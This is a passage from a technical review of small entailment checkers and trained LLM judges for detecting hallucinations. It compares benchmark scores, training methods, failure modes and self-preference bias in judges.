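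Splitting can also lose information. None of the three claims contains the word "because", so the checker can't detect that the summary gives an unsupported reason for the vote. *MiniCheck* got its results by checking whole sentences, without splitting them into smaller facts. Splitting a longer summary into sentences does seem to help, though. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) combined three commercial models and checked news summaries sentence by sentence. It caught 33 of 57 unsupported summaries in AggreFact-CNN, while one of its models caught 21 when it read each summary whole.

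### Training a checker to combine sentences

Taking the highest probability over passages fails when the evidence is spread across several of them. In the earlier Sydney Harbour Bridge example, the opening year follows only from two facts together, so if they are in separate passages, neither passage supports the claim. A larger passage can include both facts, but the checker still has to combine them.

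According to *MiniCheck*, earlier specialised checkers were poor at this, and the existing entailment datasets did not contain cases complex enough to teach it. The researchers therefore had larger models write new training examples. Their first method starts with a claim written by a person:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into separate facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination, like the two facts about the bridge.
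3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all these sentences in its own words without stating the conclusions. This document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes another version with one sentence left out. It then checks that the remaining sentence and the other facts don't imply the missing fact, and if they don't, this version becomes an example of an unsupported claim.
5. The facts are recombined into shorter claims and paired with both versions. A shorter claim that doesn't include the affected fact still has the second document's support.

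The same claim therefore appears with two similar documents and opposite labels, so counting shared words won't give the answer. The second method uses more realistic documents. It divides a human-written document into three parts and has GPT-4 summarise each part in one sentence, which serves as a claim. It then deletes sentences from that part one at a time, relabelling the claim each time, to find which sentences the claim depends on. It also pairs each claim with the other two parts, which may support it indirectly.

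The training set combined 14,000 of these examples with 21,000 from the existing entailment dataset ANLI, which were chosen because earlier entailment models had got them wrong.

### Two years on one benchmark

In 2024, the 770-million-parameter version of MiniCheck matched GPT-4 on the ten datasets that then made up LLM-AggreFact, at a four-hundredth of the cost. It scored 4 to 10 percentage points higher than earlier specialised systems. Its 7-billion-parameter successor, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, is built on the chat model InternLM 2.5. According to the model card, *Llama-3.1-Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B*, Bespoke Labs trained it on a similar mix of 35,000 examples, using Llama-3.1-405B to generate text. Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke MiniCheck* reports an LLM-AggreFact score of 77.4%, the best on the leaderboard at the time.

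The table compares this with scores for prompted models from *ThinknCheck* (Rao, Han and Callison-Burch, 2026) and the leaderboard scores that Hobbs and Hinson recorded in November 2026. All scores are balanced accuracies averaged over the datasets.

| Model | Parameters | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1B | Prompted | 55.7% |
| GPT-4 | Undisclosed | Prompted | 75.3% |
| GPT-4o | Undisclosed | Prompted | 75.9% |
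| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Undisclosed | Prompted | 77.2% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 7B | Trained checker | 77.4% |
| nimble-v4 | 9B | Decision model | 77.8% |
| nimble-v4-max | 27B | Decision model | 79.5% |

On 15 November 2026, nimble-v4-max had the highest published average. Like the rest of the top five, it is a decision model, which answers typed questions with probabilities and writes no text. Hobbs and Hinson's own system scored 79.51% (95% interval 78.5% to 80.5%) against 79.45% for nimble-v4-max, so the two are effectively tied. Hobbs and Hinson sell their system, but they also published its prediction for every claim so that others can check the score.

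The best score has therefore risen by only about 2 points since 2024. Among the six leaders, the best model under 14 billion parameters scores 0.4 points above Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, but the interval is about 2 points wide, so this difference is little evidence that it is the better judge. The wrong and debatable labels described earlier probably lower every system's score. On ExpertQA, one of the 11 datasets, the six leading models all score between 59.0% and 60.6%.

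The 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model reached 78.1% after training for the task, so size alone does not explain its low score before this training. Asking the model to reason step by step before this training lowered its score to 51.4%, close to chance.

### Checkers and prompted judges on the same items

Several other studies tested a checker and small prompted judges on the same items. In Seo and colleagues' test on corrected labels, described earlier, MiniCheck-7B scored 14 points higher than Llama-3.1-8B. The table below shows results from three more studies. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) used about 3,000 human-labelled claims about 100 people. Oukelmoun and colleagues used news summaries to compare HallDetect with judges that reasoned step by step. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan P, Narenkarthik K and Naren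 Kumar C, 2026) used 2,035 scientific and clinical claims.

| Test | Measure | Checker | Small prompted judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims about people | Accuracy | MiniCheck (770M): 83.1% | Flan-T5-11B: 80.3%; Mistral-7B: 75.4% |
| News summaries (QAGS) | F1 | HallDetect: 0.73 to 0.77 | Gemma-2-9B: 0.59; Llama-3.1-8B: 0.32 |
| Scientific and clinical claims | Macro F1 | DeBERTa (184M): 0.32 | Qwen3-8B: 0.79; Llama-3.1-8B: 0.72; Mistral-7B: 0.64 |

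On the claims about people, GPT-4o scored 84.3%, while always answering "true" would have scored 57.4%. With 3,000 claims, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so chance could explain GPT-4o's lead over MiniCheck but not MiniCheck's lead over Mistral. The test suited MiniCheck well because the input was already split into short claims. The Mistral judge was also an early model. Flan-T5-11B, an instruction-tuned model that answered a multiple-choice question, came within 3 points of MiniCheck, so the choice of judge mattered more than whether to use a judge or a checker.

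The MiniCheck comparisons don't include a Qwen3 or Phi-4 judge, and the only Gemma judge has 1 billion parameters. MiniCheck's lead over Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B may not hold against newer judges.

#### HallDetect's high recall

HallDetect beat the prompted judges on news summaries mainly by flagging far more of them as hallucinated. It caught 96% to 100% of the hallucinated summaries, depending on which language model split the text, but only 58% to 64% of the summaries it flagged were hallucinated. If about 52% of the summaries were hallucinated, as in the original QAGS-C labels described earlier, HallDetect wrongly flagged 58% to 78% of the summaries that were not. At that rate, flagging every summary would score an F1 of 0.68.

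Oukelmoun and colleagues also ran the same entailment model once on each whole article and summary. It caught 52% of the hallucinated summaries, and 83% of its flags were correct. With the same assumed share, its balanced accuracy works out to 70%, against 61% to 69% for HallDetect. Splitting the text made the checker much more sensitive, but probably no better at separating sound summaries from hallucinated ones. Taking the highest contradiction probability over 31 passages gives the model many chances to flag a contradiction that isn't there.

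The Llama-3.1-8B judge had the opposite problem. Its F1 of 0.32 means it caught less than a quarter of the hallucinated summaries, unless its flags were less accurate than random ones. All the prompted judges were compressed to about 4 bits per weight, which may have lowered their accuracy. HallDetect used the same compressed models, but only to split the text into claims.

HallDetect also did best on FalseSum, a set of summaries with planted errors, and on TofuEval, which contains summaries of dialogues. Its best F1 on TofuEval was only 0.36, and 78% of the flags that produced that score were false alarms. On biomedical questions, simpler methods sometimes matched or beat it. Oukelmoun and colleagues did not test MiniCheck, but they call comparing HallDetect with it the most important next experiment.

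#### A checker that could hardly answer "not enough evidence"

The comparison on scientific and clinical claims seems to show the reverse, with Qwen3-8B far ahead of the entailment model. Each model received the same five sentences from the source and had to answer "support", "contradict" or "not enough evidence". The language models read the five sentences together. The entailment model read one at a time, and the study added up its entailment and contradiction probabilities, weighted by each sentence's relevance, to get totals E and C. The support score was

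E / (E + C)

A score of 0.52 or more counted as "support", a score of 0.48 or less counted as "contradict", and only the narrow range in between counted as "not enough evidence". Neutral probabilities did not affect the score. If five equally relevant but uninformative sentences each have an entailment probability of 0.02 and a contradiction probability of 0.01, the support score is 0.67 and the verdict is "support", even though each sentence has a neutral probability of 0.97.

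"Not enough evidence" was the correct answer for half of the claims. Lakshmi Narayanan P and colleagues had chosen the rule on a development set that contained no such claims, so it could not be penalised for getting them wrong. The entailment model's score of 0.32 is therefore weak evidence of how well it recognises support. The ranking of the three language models is more informative because they worked under identical conditions. Qwen3-8B led Mistral-7B by a large margin.

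### Why the laptop checkers failed on summaries

*How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (Faujdar and Kadvani, 2026) compared methods that run on an ordinary laptop processor: word overlap, two measures of similarity in meaning, the 184-million-parameter DeBERTa entailment model, and a mix of entailment and similarity. The study used items from HaluEval and did not include a prompted judge.

The mixed method had an AUROC of 0.873 for answers to questions and 0.749 for dialogue. On summaries, every method was near chance, from 0.469 to 0.574. The main cause turned out to be the input limit. The entailment model received only the first 800 characters of each source, but the median source had 3,458. With different input settings, the same model did better:

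| Input to the entailment model | AUROC on summaries |
|---|---|
| First 400 characters | 0.507 |
| First 800 characters | 0.567 |
| First 1,600 characters | 0.629 |
| First 3,200 characters | 0.577 |
| All passages, minimum over sentences | 0.633 |
| All passages, mean over sentences | 0.683 |

Performance fell again at 3,200 characters because the model is configured for 512 tokens and the median input was 629. Checking every summary sentence against every passage avoids the limit but requires about 20 times as many checks. At the measured speed of 3.9 checks per second, each summary would take roughly five seconds.

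The mean ranked summaries better than the minimum did, even though the minimum should catch HaluEval's errors, which are small changes inside mostly faithful summaries. The checker's own mistakes probably hurt the minimum more, as with the sentence labels described earlier.

For question answering, one similarity measure scored 0.821, ahead of the entailment model's 0.795. Faujdar and Kadvani got this score by counting *greater* similarity to the source as a sign of hallucination, because the false answers that ChatGPT wrote for HaluEval tend to reuse the source's wording. Real hallucinations may not have this pattern, so the score may not apply to them.

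### Where checkers go wrong

Long sources remain difficult even for checkers that can accept them. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B takes up to 32,000 tokens, but the synthetic documents used to train the original MiniCheck averaged under 200 words. *PremiseCheck* (2026) compared statements in peer reviews with the full research papers to find factual errors in the reviews. The system had an AUROC of 0.630 with Jev, a commercial decision model, and 0.540 with MiniCheck-7B in its place. Some statements concerned general knowledge, which MiniCheck cannot look up in the paper, but leaving those to Jev raised the AUROC only to 0.568. MiniCheck gave 25.5% of the statements a support probability below 0.3, compared with 11.2% for Jev, which suggests that MiniCheck rejected many sound statements.

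One of the decision models in Hobbs and Hinson's system also did worse on longer documents. It scored 80.2% on documents under 200 words and 74.7% on those of 800 words or more, although the two groups had different mixes of datasets.

Inference over several steps is a second weakness, despite MiniCheck's training. Rao and colleagues turned school maths problems into documents and paired each with a correct claim and one containing a plausible wrong number. MiniCheck-7B judged 51.3% of the claims correctly, where guessing would get 50%. It also scored exactly 50.0% on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the score a model would get by giving every claim the same label. The SciFact result may not be reliable, because one of their own models scored 21.7% on it, far below chance, and they don't explain why.

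The smaller MiniCheck can miss even easy inferences. It accepted a claim that named one of the geologist Karl Georg von Raumer's major works but rejected "Raumer published books". *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* notes that the supported claims this model wrongly rejects tend to be vague or to need extra reasoning.

Claims can also become unclear when separated from the surrounding text. "She asked for one before then" can't be checked without knowing who asked, for what and before when. Oukelmoun and colleagues identify such lost references as HallDetect's main bottleneck because they lead to false contradictions. Checkers also do worse on unfinished sentences. When Harary and colleagues cut RAGTruth summary sentences off partway through, MiniCheck's F1 for detecting unfaithful text was 33.3 out of 100, compared with 47.6 for a model trained on such fragments.

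A language model can rewrite each claim to stand alone, replacing pronouns with names, but the rewriting can introduce errors. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* gives an idea of how much noise such processing adds. Its pipeline kept only claims that MiniCheck had accepted, used Llama 3 8B to merge them into paragraphs, then split the paragraphs into claims and checked them again. Every claim should have passed, but only 94.4% did for text originally written by Mistral and 92.7% for text by Llama 2. In a sample of 20 texts with errors, the merging step had invented information in five.

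An entailment checker gives a probability without a reason. In the pool example, a reviewer can't tell from the score of 0.08 whether the source contradicts the claim about the meeting or just doesn't mention it. Checking claims separately at least shows which one failed, and HallDetect also keeps the passages that most strongly support and contradict a claim.

### Where prompted judges go wrong

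A prompted judge can read the whole text in context and describe what is wrong with it, but its accuracy depends on the prompt and on how a program reads its answer. Seo and colleagues found that adding nine worked examples significantly improved the scores of language models used as fact-checkers. In the test on claims about people, a judge based partly on Llama 2 scored 73.2% when the program read its printed answers and 69.2% when the program compared the probabilities of "True" and "False". An entailment checker needs no instructions, but its users still have to choose a cut-off and a passage length. LLM-AggreFact's makers recommend trying a separate cut-off for each kind of text, which made MiniCheck slightly more accurate.

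How much compute a checker saves depends on its size. MiniCheck-7B is as large as many small judges, so one check should take about as much compute as a one-word verdict from a 7-billion-parameter judge. A checker saves more if the judge would write out its reasoning, or if a checker with under a billion parameters is accurate enough. Bespoke Labs reports that both MiniCheck sizes process over 500 documents a minute on one 48-gigabyte graphics card. At that speed, the 130 to 205 checks for a short biography would take at most 25 seconds.

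Prompted judges can also answer from memory when they should be using the source. *ClaimCheck* (2025) asked Qwen3-4B to fact-check real-world claims without evidence. It was right 52.0% of the time, compared with 76.4% for a full system that searched the web. Part of the 52.0% may come from guessing the most common verdict, but some probably reflects stored knowledge. That knowledge helps with judging factuality but can distort a faithfulness score, for example when a judge passes a true statement that the source never makes.

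A developer can test whether a judge relies on the source by changing a well-known fact in it, such as the year a bridge opened, and leaving the summary unchanged. If the judge does rely on the source, it should flag the summary. MiniCheck-7B is worth testing too, since it started out as a general chat model and may have kept some of that model's knowledge.

### When the checker and the judge disagree

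Agreement between a checker and a judge is strong evidence if they make different mistakes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 summaries contain hallucinations, and the checker and the judge each catch 80% of those and correctly pass 80% of the sound ones. If their errors are independent, the results are:

| | Hallucinated | Sound | Share hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 64 | 36 | 64% |
| They disagree | 32 | 288 | 10% |
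| Both pass | 4 | 576 | 0.7% |

Of the 320 summaries on which the two tools disagree, 32 contain hallucinations, the same 10% rate as in the whole set. When two equally accurate tools disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the evaluator knows no more than before. These summaries are a good place for a reviewer to look, because the 580 that both tools passed contain only four hallucinations.

In practice, a checker and a judge make some of the same errors, so their agreement will usually be weaker evidence than this. They may still share fewer errors than the panels of similar judges described earlier, because the checker learned from different data. The best evidence comes from larger models. In Hobbs and Hinson's system, two decision models of undisclosed size both passed 5,911 claims with high confidence. Human annotators had labeled 98.7% of those claims as supported, compared with 78%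 of claims across the whole test set.

Answering "not enough evidence" whenever the entailment model and the language model disagree works less well. Lakshmi Narayanan P and colleagues expected this rule to reduce mistakes, but it lowered Qwen3-8B's macro F1 from 0.79 to 0.74 and also hurt the other two judges, because the weaker entailment model often overruled correct "support" or "contradict" verdicts.

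When a small judge and an entailment checker disagree, the first causes to check depend on which one flagged the text. If the checker flags a claim that the judge passes, the claim may have lost its context or may need facts from two passages, or the judge may have relied on memory. If the judge flags a text that the checker passes, splitting the text into claims may have dropped a link such as "because", or the judge may be applying a stricter standard.

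A small judge and an entailment checker can be equally accurate and still disagree often because one is stricter than the other. On a sample of 2,992 claims, one of Hobbs and Hinson's decision models passed 89.5% of supported claims and caught 67.8% of unsupported ones. A general-purpose model passed 79.7% and caught 79.5%, yet their balanced accuracies were within a point of each other. Most disagreements of this kind disappear when the checker's cut-off is adjusted so that it flags about as many texts as the judge does. Those that remain are more likely to reflect a real difference over what the source supports.

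## Does training a small model to judge make it more reliable?

Training usually makes a small judge more accurate on the task it was trained for, but much of the gain can disappear when the criterion or the prompt changes. Training raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 67.2 to 83.8 on Seo and colleagues' corrected fact-checking test. Two older judges trained to grade general quality got only 44% to 63% of items right when used to detect hallucinations.

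### From labelled examples to a trained judge

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way to train a small judge. Developers collect texts that people or a larger model have evaluated, put each text into a fixed prompt, and train the small model to produce the evaluation. They can also create the labels by having a model write one claim that a document supports and another that it doesn't.

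If the judge has to give reasons, a larger model (the teacher) normally writes examples of them. Known labels then divide the teacher's replies into correct and incorrect ones. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, distinguish three ways to use them:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the judge to reproduce the correct replies.
- Preference training uses a correct and an incorrect reply to the same item, and makes the correct one more probable relative to the other. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common method.
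- Reinforcement learning needs only the labels. The judge writes its own reasons and earns a reward when its verdict is right. *RLSeek* (2026) also makes the judge quote the source at each step.

For the claim that a public meeting will take place before the Mill Lane pool closes, a correct reply would be "Unsupported: a councillor asked for a meeting, but the council has not set a date." An incorrect one would be "Supported: the source mentions a public meeting before the closure." Both sound reasonable, so a judge can't learn to tell them apart by style alone.

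### HalluGuard and its teacher

HalluGuard is a 4-billion-parameter judge that decides whether a document supports a claim and explains why. Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2025), in *HalluGuard*, trained it without human labels:

1. They filtered 250,000 web pages down to 86,024 and had Llama-3.3-70B rewrite each one in one of 18 styles.
2. The same model wrote one claim per document. Half the claims had the document's support, a quarter contradicted it and a quarter added outside information.
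3. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B each judged every claim and gave reasons. The larger model's reply became the preferred one and the smaller model's the rejected one.
4. The researchers dropped pairs in which Qwen3-32B contradicted the intended label. They also dropped pairs unless both Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral Large 2 chose the preferred reply. This left 75,360 pairs.
5. They trained Qwen3-4B on these pairs with odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which combines supervised and preference training.

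ORPO minimises

loss = −log p(preferred) − λ × log σ( log( odds(preferred) / odds(rejected) ) ), with odds = p / (1 − p)

Here p is the model's average per-token probability for a reply, σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and λ sets the balance between the two parts. The first part trains the judge to produce the preferred reply, and the second widens the gap in probability between that reply and the other.

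In the ACL version of their paper, Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2026) report that HalluGuard had a balanced accuracy of 77.1% on LLM-AggreFact, compared with 77.4% for MiniCheck-7B and 75.9% for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

The October 2025 version reported 75.7% for HalluGuard, along with scores for the untrained model and the teacher. The table shows balanced accuracy on five of the 11 datasets and the average over all 11.

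| Dataset | Untrained Qwen3-4B | HalluGuard | Teacher (Qwen3-32B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE (claims from Wikipedia) | 68.9% | 80.1% | 80.6% |
| ClaimVerify (search-engine answers) | 64.8% | 73.6% | 73.3% |
| FactCheck | 78.7% | 77.8% | 77.9% |
| RAGTruth | 83.7% | 84.0% | 85.9% |
| AggreFact-CNN | 64.9% | 61.1% | 69.1% |
| Average of all 11 | 73.8% | 75.7% | 77.6% |

Training Qwen3-4B to produce HalluGuard added 1.9 points on average across eleven datasets, and nearly all of that gain came from WiCE and ClaimVerify. On the other nine, the average gain was 0.1 points, and the score fell on five. Most of HalluGuard's accuracy was therefore already present in Qwen3-4B, a recent and strong model for its size.

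Some of the gain may also come from better formatting. Bergeron and colleagues counted any reply that broke the required JSON structure as wrong, which could have lowered the untrained model's score. Format errors probably also explain why a version trained only with supervised fine-tuning scored 48.1%, slightly worse than chance. That result is poor evidence that preference training improved the judge's ability to recognise hallucinations.

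On RAGTruth, HalluGuard caught 984 of 1,266 hallucinated claims and passed 91% of the sound ones. But there were 15,045 sound claims, so it also raised 1,396 false alarms, and only 41% of the claims it flagged were hallucinated.

### Practice on claims that need several steps

Seo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to judge claims whose evidence is spread over several documents. To make the training examples, Llama-3.1-405B extracted a fact from one Wikipedia article, generated a question about it and answered the question from another article. For instance, "Computers can execute programs" led to "What is a computer program?" and then to the article on computer programs. The model repeated this to build a chain of facts, then combined them into one statement. To make a statement unsupported, it removed some of the documents or changed a detail. It also wrote the reasoning for the small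 model to learn from.

One version of the judge trained on 57,000 examples from the entailment dataset ANLI. The other, ClearCheck, trained on those plus 25,200 of the new examples. The scores below are macro F1 on ClearFacts, the corrected test set described earlier. Hover contains claims that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, and CoverBench includes complex material such as financial tables.

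| Judge | Hover | CoverBench | All of ClearFacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on ANLI | 75.6 | 58.5 | 81.1 |
| ClearCheck (8B) | 81.0 | 66.0 | 83.8 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 74.9 | 59.3 | 81.2 |
| o1 with nine worked examples | 85.3 | 75.1 | 88.7 |

An appendix gives ClearCheck somewhat higher scores on the two subsets (83.9 and 69.0), which fit its overall score better. With either set of scores, the new examples helped most on multi-step claims, as intended. The gain on Hover is less surprising, because both Hover and the training examples link facts across Wikipedia articles. CoverBench looks much less like the training data, so the 7.5-point gain there is better evidence that the judge learned something general about combining facts.

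Most of the overall improvement came from ordinary entailment data. The untrained model scored 67.2, or 73.9 with nine worked examples in the prompt. Training on ANLI alone raised the score to 81.1, and the multi-step examples added another 2.7 points.

#### Should a trained judge write out its reasons?

ClearCheck scored 83.8 whether it reasoned first or gave only a verdict. It was trained to do both, and a version trained to give only verdicts scored 80.9. Training on reasoning therefore seems to have improved the judge even when it didn't write out its reasoning, so a developer could keep the accuracy without generating long replies.

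Other trained judges scored lower without written reasoning. HalluGuard's score fell from 75.7% to 67.6%, probably because all its training replies included reasoning. For the 1-billion-parameter judge that Rao and colleagues trained, removing the reasoning step lowered the score from 78.1% to 57.5%.

That judge scored 78.1% on LLM-AggreFact, the benchmark from which Rao and colleagues built its 24,100 training examples. It scored 64.7% on SciFact's scientific claims. The two benchmarks may differ in difficulty, but a score on unfamiliar data better predicts how such a judge will do on a developer's own texts.

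### Training on a small set of human scores

In *More Human, More Efficient*, Wang and Lee (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter judge on human scores. They wrote 97 questions about the Singapore Prison Service's website and had seven small models answer each one, for a total of 679 answers. Experts gave each answer two sets of scores, from −2 to 2, on six criteria, including accuracy, relevance and clarity.

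Wang and Lee used a quantised version of Qwen3-1.7B as the judge. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, which saves memory but makes the weights less precise. At 4 bits, 1.7 billion weights take up about 0.85 gigabytes, compared with 3.4 gigabytes at 16 bits. Wang and Lee kept the quantised weights fixed and trained a small set of additional ones.

They measured agreement with the experts by Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of raters and can count large disagreements more heavily than small ones:

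α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

As with kappa, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The abstract reports that the trained judge scored 0.23 higher than the best proprietary model, but the gap in the results table is 0.33, with 0.577 for the judge and 0.246 for GPT-5-mini. These scores mean that the judge's disagreement was 42% of the level expected by chance, and GPT-5-mini's was 75%.

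The judge's score may be too high because a test item could have a near-copy in the training data, with the same answer and the same expert scores. Before setting aside 10% of the dataset for testing, Wang and Lee enlarged it with altered copies, in which they reworded the instructions, reordered the parts of the prompt or removed random tokens. Without the added copies, the best version reached 0.438, which is still well above GPT-5-mini, and near-copies are less likely to explain that score.

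The comparison also favours a judge that has learned how these particular experts use the scale. Unlike a correlation, alpha falls if a judge ranks the answers exactly as the experts do but scores each one a point higher. Learning the scale is useful if the aim is to reproduce the experts' scores, but it doesn't show that the judge finds more false statements. The reported alpha also combines six criteria, only one of which was accuracy.

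Wang and Lee also tested the same method on a dataset of emotions in text. They trained a new small model for this task, and it was right 81.6% of the time, compared with 51.8% for the best GPT model. This suggests that the method works on different tasks, but doesn't show whether a single trained judge would.

### General judges with a new criterion or prompt

Some developers have tried to train a single judge that can apply any rubric. Prometheus (2023) scores answers against criteria the user supplies, and Prometheus 2 (2024) added pairwise comparison, as Tiwari summarises. Such a judge is useful only if it follows criteria that weren't in its training data.

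Huang and colleagues tested the first Prometheus and three other judges of 7 or 13 billion parameters on one another's test sets. Each did well on data like its training data. On Prometheus's own test, the correlation with the reference scores was 0.86 for Prometheus-13B, 0.74 for GPT-4, and only about 0.4 for JudgeLM-7B, which was trained to compare pairs of answers.

They then asked two of the judges to detect hallucinations in HaluEval. The table shows accuracy.

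| Judge | Answers to questions | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus-7B | 47.9% | 44.5% | 51.0% |
| Auto-J-13B | 58.3% | 53.1% | 63.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 57.5% | 62.6% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4 | 72.5% | 72.0% | 84.5% |

These results make the two small judges look better than they are, because Huang and colleagues searched for the cut-off that suited each one best. Both did slightly better with their original prompts, which asked about general quality, than with prompts about factuality. The factuality prompts seem to have had little effect on what the judges assessed.

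Other changes to the prompt also failed. Adding worked examples lowered JudgeLM-7B's accuracy on its own test from 82.4% to 68.6%. When Huang and colleagues prompted it to reason before its verdict, its output stayed in the old format. The four judges were also biased towards polished answers. When the worse answer in a pair looked better on the surface, they chose correctly only 17% to 47% of the time, compared with 64% to 77% for GPT-4. Many hallucinations are fluent and detailed, so this bias would be a serious fault in a hallucination judge.

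These judges date from 2023 and were built on models much weaker than Qwen3-4B, so newer judges may follow instructions better after training. But they could still become narrow classifiers, which, according to the study, happens when a general model is trained on one task with one prompt. HalluGuard and ClearCheck had an easier test of generalisation, because the documents changed but the question was always whether the source supported the claim.

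A developer can reduce errors by using the trained judge only where it is confident. Huang and colleagues kept JudgeLM-7B's verdicts on the half of the items where it was most confident and sent the other half to GPT-4. Average accuracy over four test sets rose from 69.7% to 77.5%, close to the 78.9% for GPT-4 alone.

### Newer models and unfamiliar questions

Even if the criterion and prompt stay the same, the texts being judged change whenever a developer replaces the model that writes them. Singh and colleagues trained judges based on Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model to pick the correct answer from a pair. The training answers came from older, weaker models, and the test included answers from newer, stronger ones. On competition maths, every judge did worse on the newer models' answers.

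The newer answers may be harder to judge, so comparing the original judges with ones trained on those answers is more informative. Retraining on the newer answers always helped. Retraining with DPO raised accuracy by 4.3 points for Ministral-8B and 7.6 for the 24-billion-parameter judge. The retrained judges did about as well on the older models' answers as the original judges had.

Nearly all the judges also did worse on new questions than on new answers to questions from their training data. This makes a random split of the data risky. If ten summaries of the same article are divided between training and test sets, the test score may be a poor measure of how well the judge will handle other articles.

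Singh and colleagues studied maths and multiple-choice questions. A faithfulness judge may depend less on having seen the question before, because its prompt includes the source. A developer can check this by testing the judge on summaries where neither the documents nor the summarising model appeared in its training data. If the judge does poorly, *JudgePanel* (2026) suggests training it further on 200 to 500 human-labelled examples from the new domain.

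### Does a trained judge inherit its teacher's errors?

Indirect evidence suggests that a judge picks up its teacher's weaknesses as well as its strengths. HalluGuard's balanced accuracy was within 1 point of its teacher's on seven of the 11 datasets, compared with only two for the untrained model. On FactCheck, the untrained model scored slightly higher than the teacher, and training lowered its score to the teacher's level. But two judges can have the same accuracy and make different mistakes, so these results don't prove that HalluGuard copied its teacher's particular errors.

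GPT-4 produced the reference scores in Prometheus's own test. Prometheus-13B matched them more closely than a later version of GPT-4 did, so it must have learned features of those scores that the later version didn't share. Some of these features were probably mistakes or arbitrary choices, and a model scores higher on the test by reproducing them.

Huang and colleagues also trained three judges on the same labels. Two were versions of the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, and the third was a DeBERTa model about 20 times smaller. On the JudgeLM test, the F1 agreement between any two of them was 83 to 85 out of 100, but their agreement with GPT-4 was only 64 to 65. The training labels seem to have shaped their verdicts more than the choice of model did, so a panel of such judges would add little to a single one.

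Filtering removes only some of the teacher's errors. Qwen3-32B agreed with the intended label on 96.5% of HalluGuard's synthetic claims, but its balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact's human labels was 77.6%. Errors in the human labels explain part of the gap, but the synthetic claims were probably also easier than real hallucinations. Suppose Llama-3.3-70B writes a claim that goes slightly beyond the document and labels it "supported". If Qwen3-32B also accepts the claim, the claim can pass every filter, and the small judge learns to accept similar ones.

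Training on human labels avoids the teacher model's errors but can teach the small model the annotators' errors instead. To measure how many of the teacher's errors a judge has learned, a developer can test the small model before and after training on carefully labelled items that the teacher got wrong. If it gets 50 of 100 such items wrong before training and 80 wrong after, while its accuracy on other items improves, it has probably learned the teacher's mistakes.

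## Do judges favour text they wrote themselves?

Many judges overrate their own answers, but some underrate them, and there are small judges of both kinds. Much of the apparent self-preference in the smallest models is inaccuracy, because a judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones will pass many bad ones, including its own.

### Separating preference from quality

A judge that usually picks its own answer may be biased, or its answers may be better. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each compared their own answers with the other's on the same 500 questions. Llama picked its own answer 54.0% of the time, and Qwen picked its own 59.7% of the time. If both judges were unbiased, these shares would add up to 100%. They add up to 113.7%, so at least one judge favoured its own answers, but we can't tell which from these two figures.

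Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, who ran this test, add a "gold judgment" from a panel of three other models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3). The panel's vote stands in for the true quality of the answers, and subtracting it leaves the bias:

self-preference score = share of pairs where the judge picks its own answer − share where the panel picks that answer

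The panel preferred Llama's answer in 47.9% of pairs and Qwen's in 52.1%. Llama chose its own answer in 54.0% of pairs and Qwen chose its own in 59.7%, so both judges overrated their own answers by similar amounts (6.1 and 7.6 points).

The correction can also remove an apparent bias. Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answers over Llama-3.1-70B's 52.3% of the time, less often than the panel did (54.5%). Qwen looks slightly biased only when compared with Llama, which picked Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time.

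The panel is imperfect. On 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models, people preferred the larger model's answer 63 times and the panel preferred it 66 times, but the panel and people agreed on only 74 of the pairs. Scores of 2 or 3 points could easily be noise.

Chen, Wang and colleagues also had Qwen2.5 judges of different sizes compare their own answers with those from Llama-3.1-70B. The 0.5-billion-parameter judge scored 41.7 points and the 14-billion one scored 2.1, and the researchers conclude that larger models are less biased. However, a weak judge can get a high score by guessing. If the panel prefers a tiny model's answers 5% of the time and the model chooses at random, it will pick its own answers 50% of the time and score 45 points without favouring itself. Guessing can't explain the result for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, because their scores would add up to zero if both were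 guessing, but they add up to 13.7 points.

### Questions with a known answer

Researchers can measure bias without a panel on questions whose answers a program can check. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models answer questions in maths, coding and general knowledge. Each model then compared its answers with those of seven other models. It saw every pair in both orders and could call a tie.

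Models that answered more questions correctly also preferred their own answers more often, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.82 on the three tests. Most of this preference was justified. On maths problems where only one of the two answers was right, when Llama-3.3-70B picked its own answer, that answer was correct 96.6% of the time.

Self-preference is harmful when the judge's own answer is wrong and the other is right. Stronger models chose their own answer in a larger share of these cases, but they gave fewer wrong answers to begin with. For example, if a small judge's answer is the wrong one in 60 of 100 pairs and it chooses that answer in half of them, it makes 30 harmful choices. A large judge whose answer is the wrong one in 20 pairs, and who chooses it in three quarters of them, would make 15.

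The factual questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and the judges had no reference answer. The table covers pairs in which exactly one answer was right.

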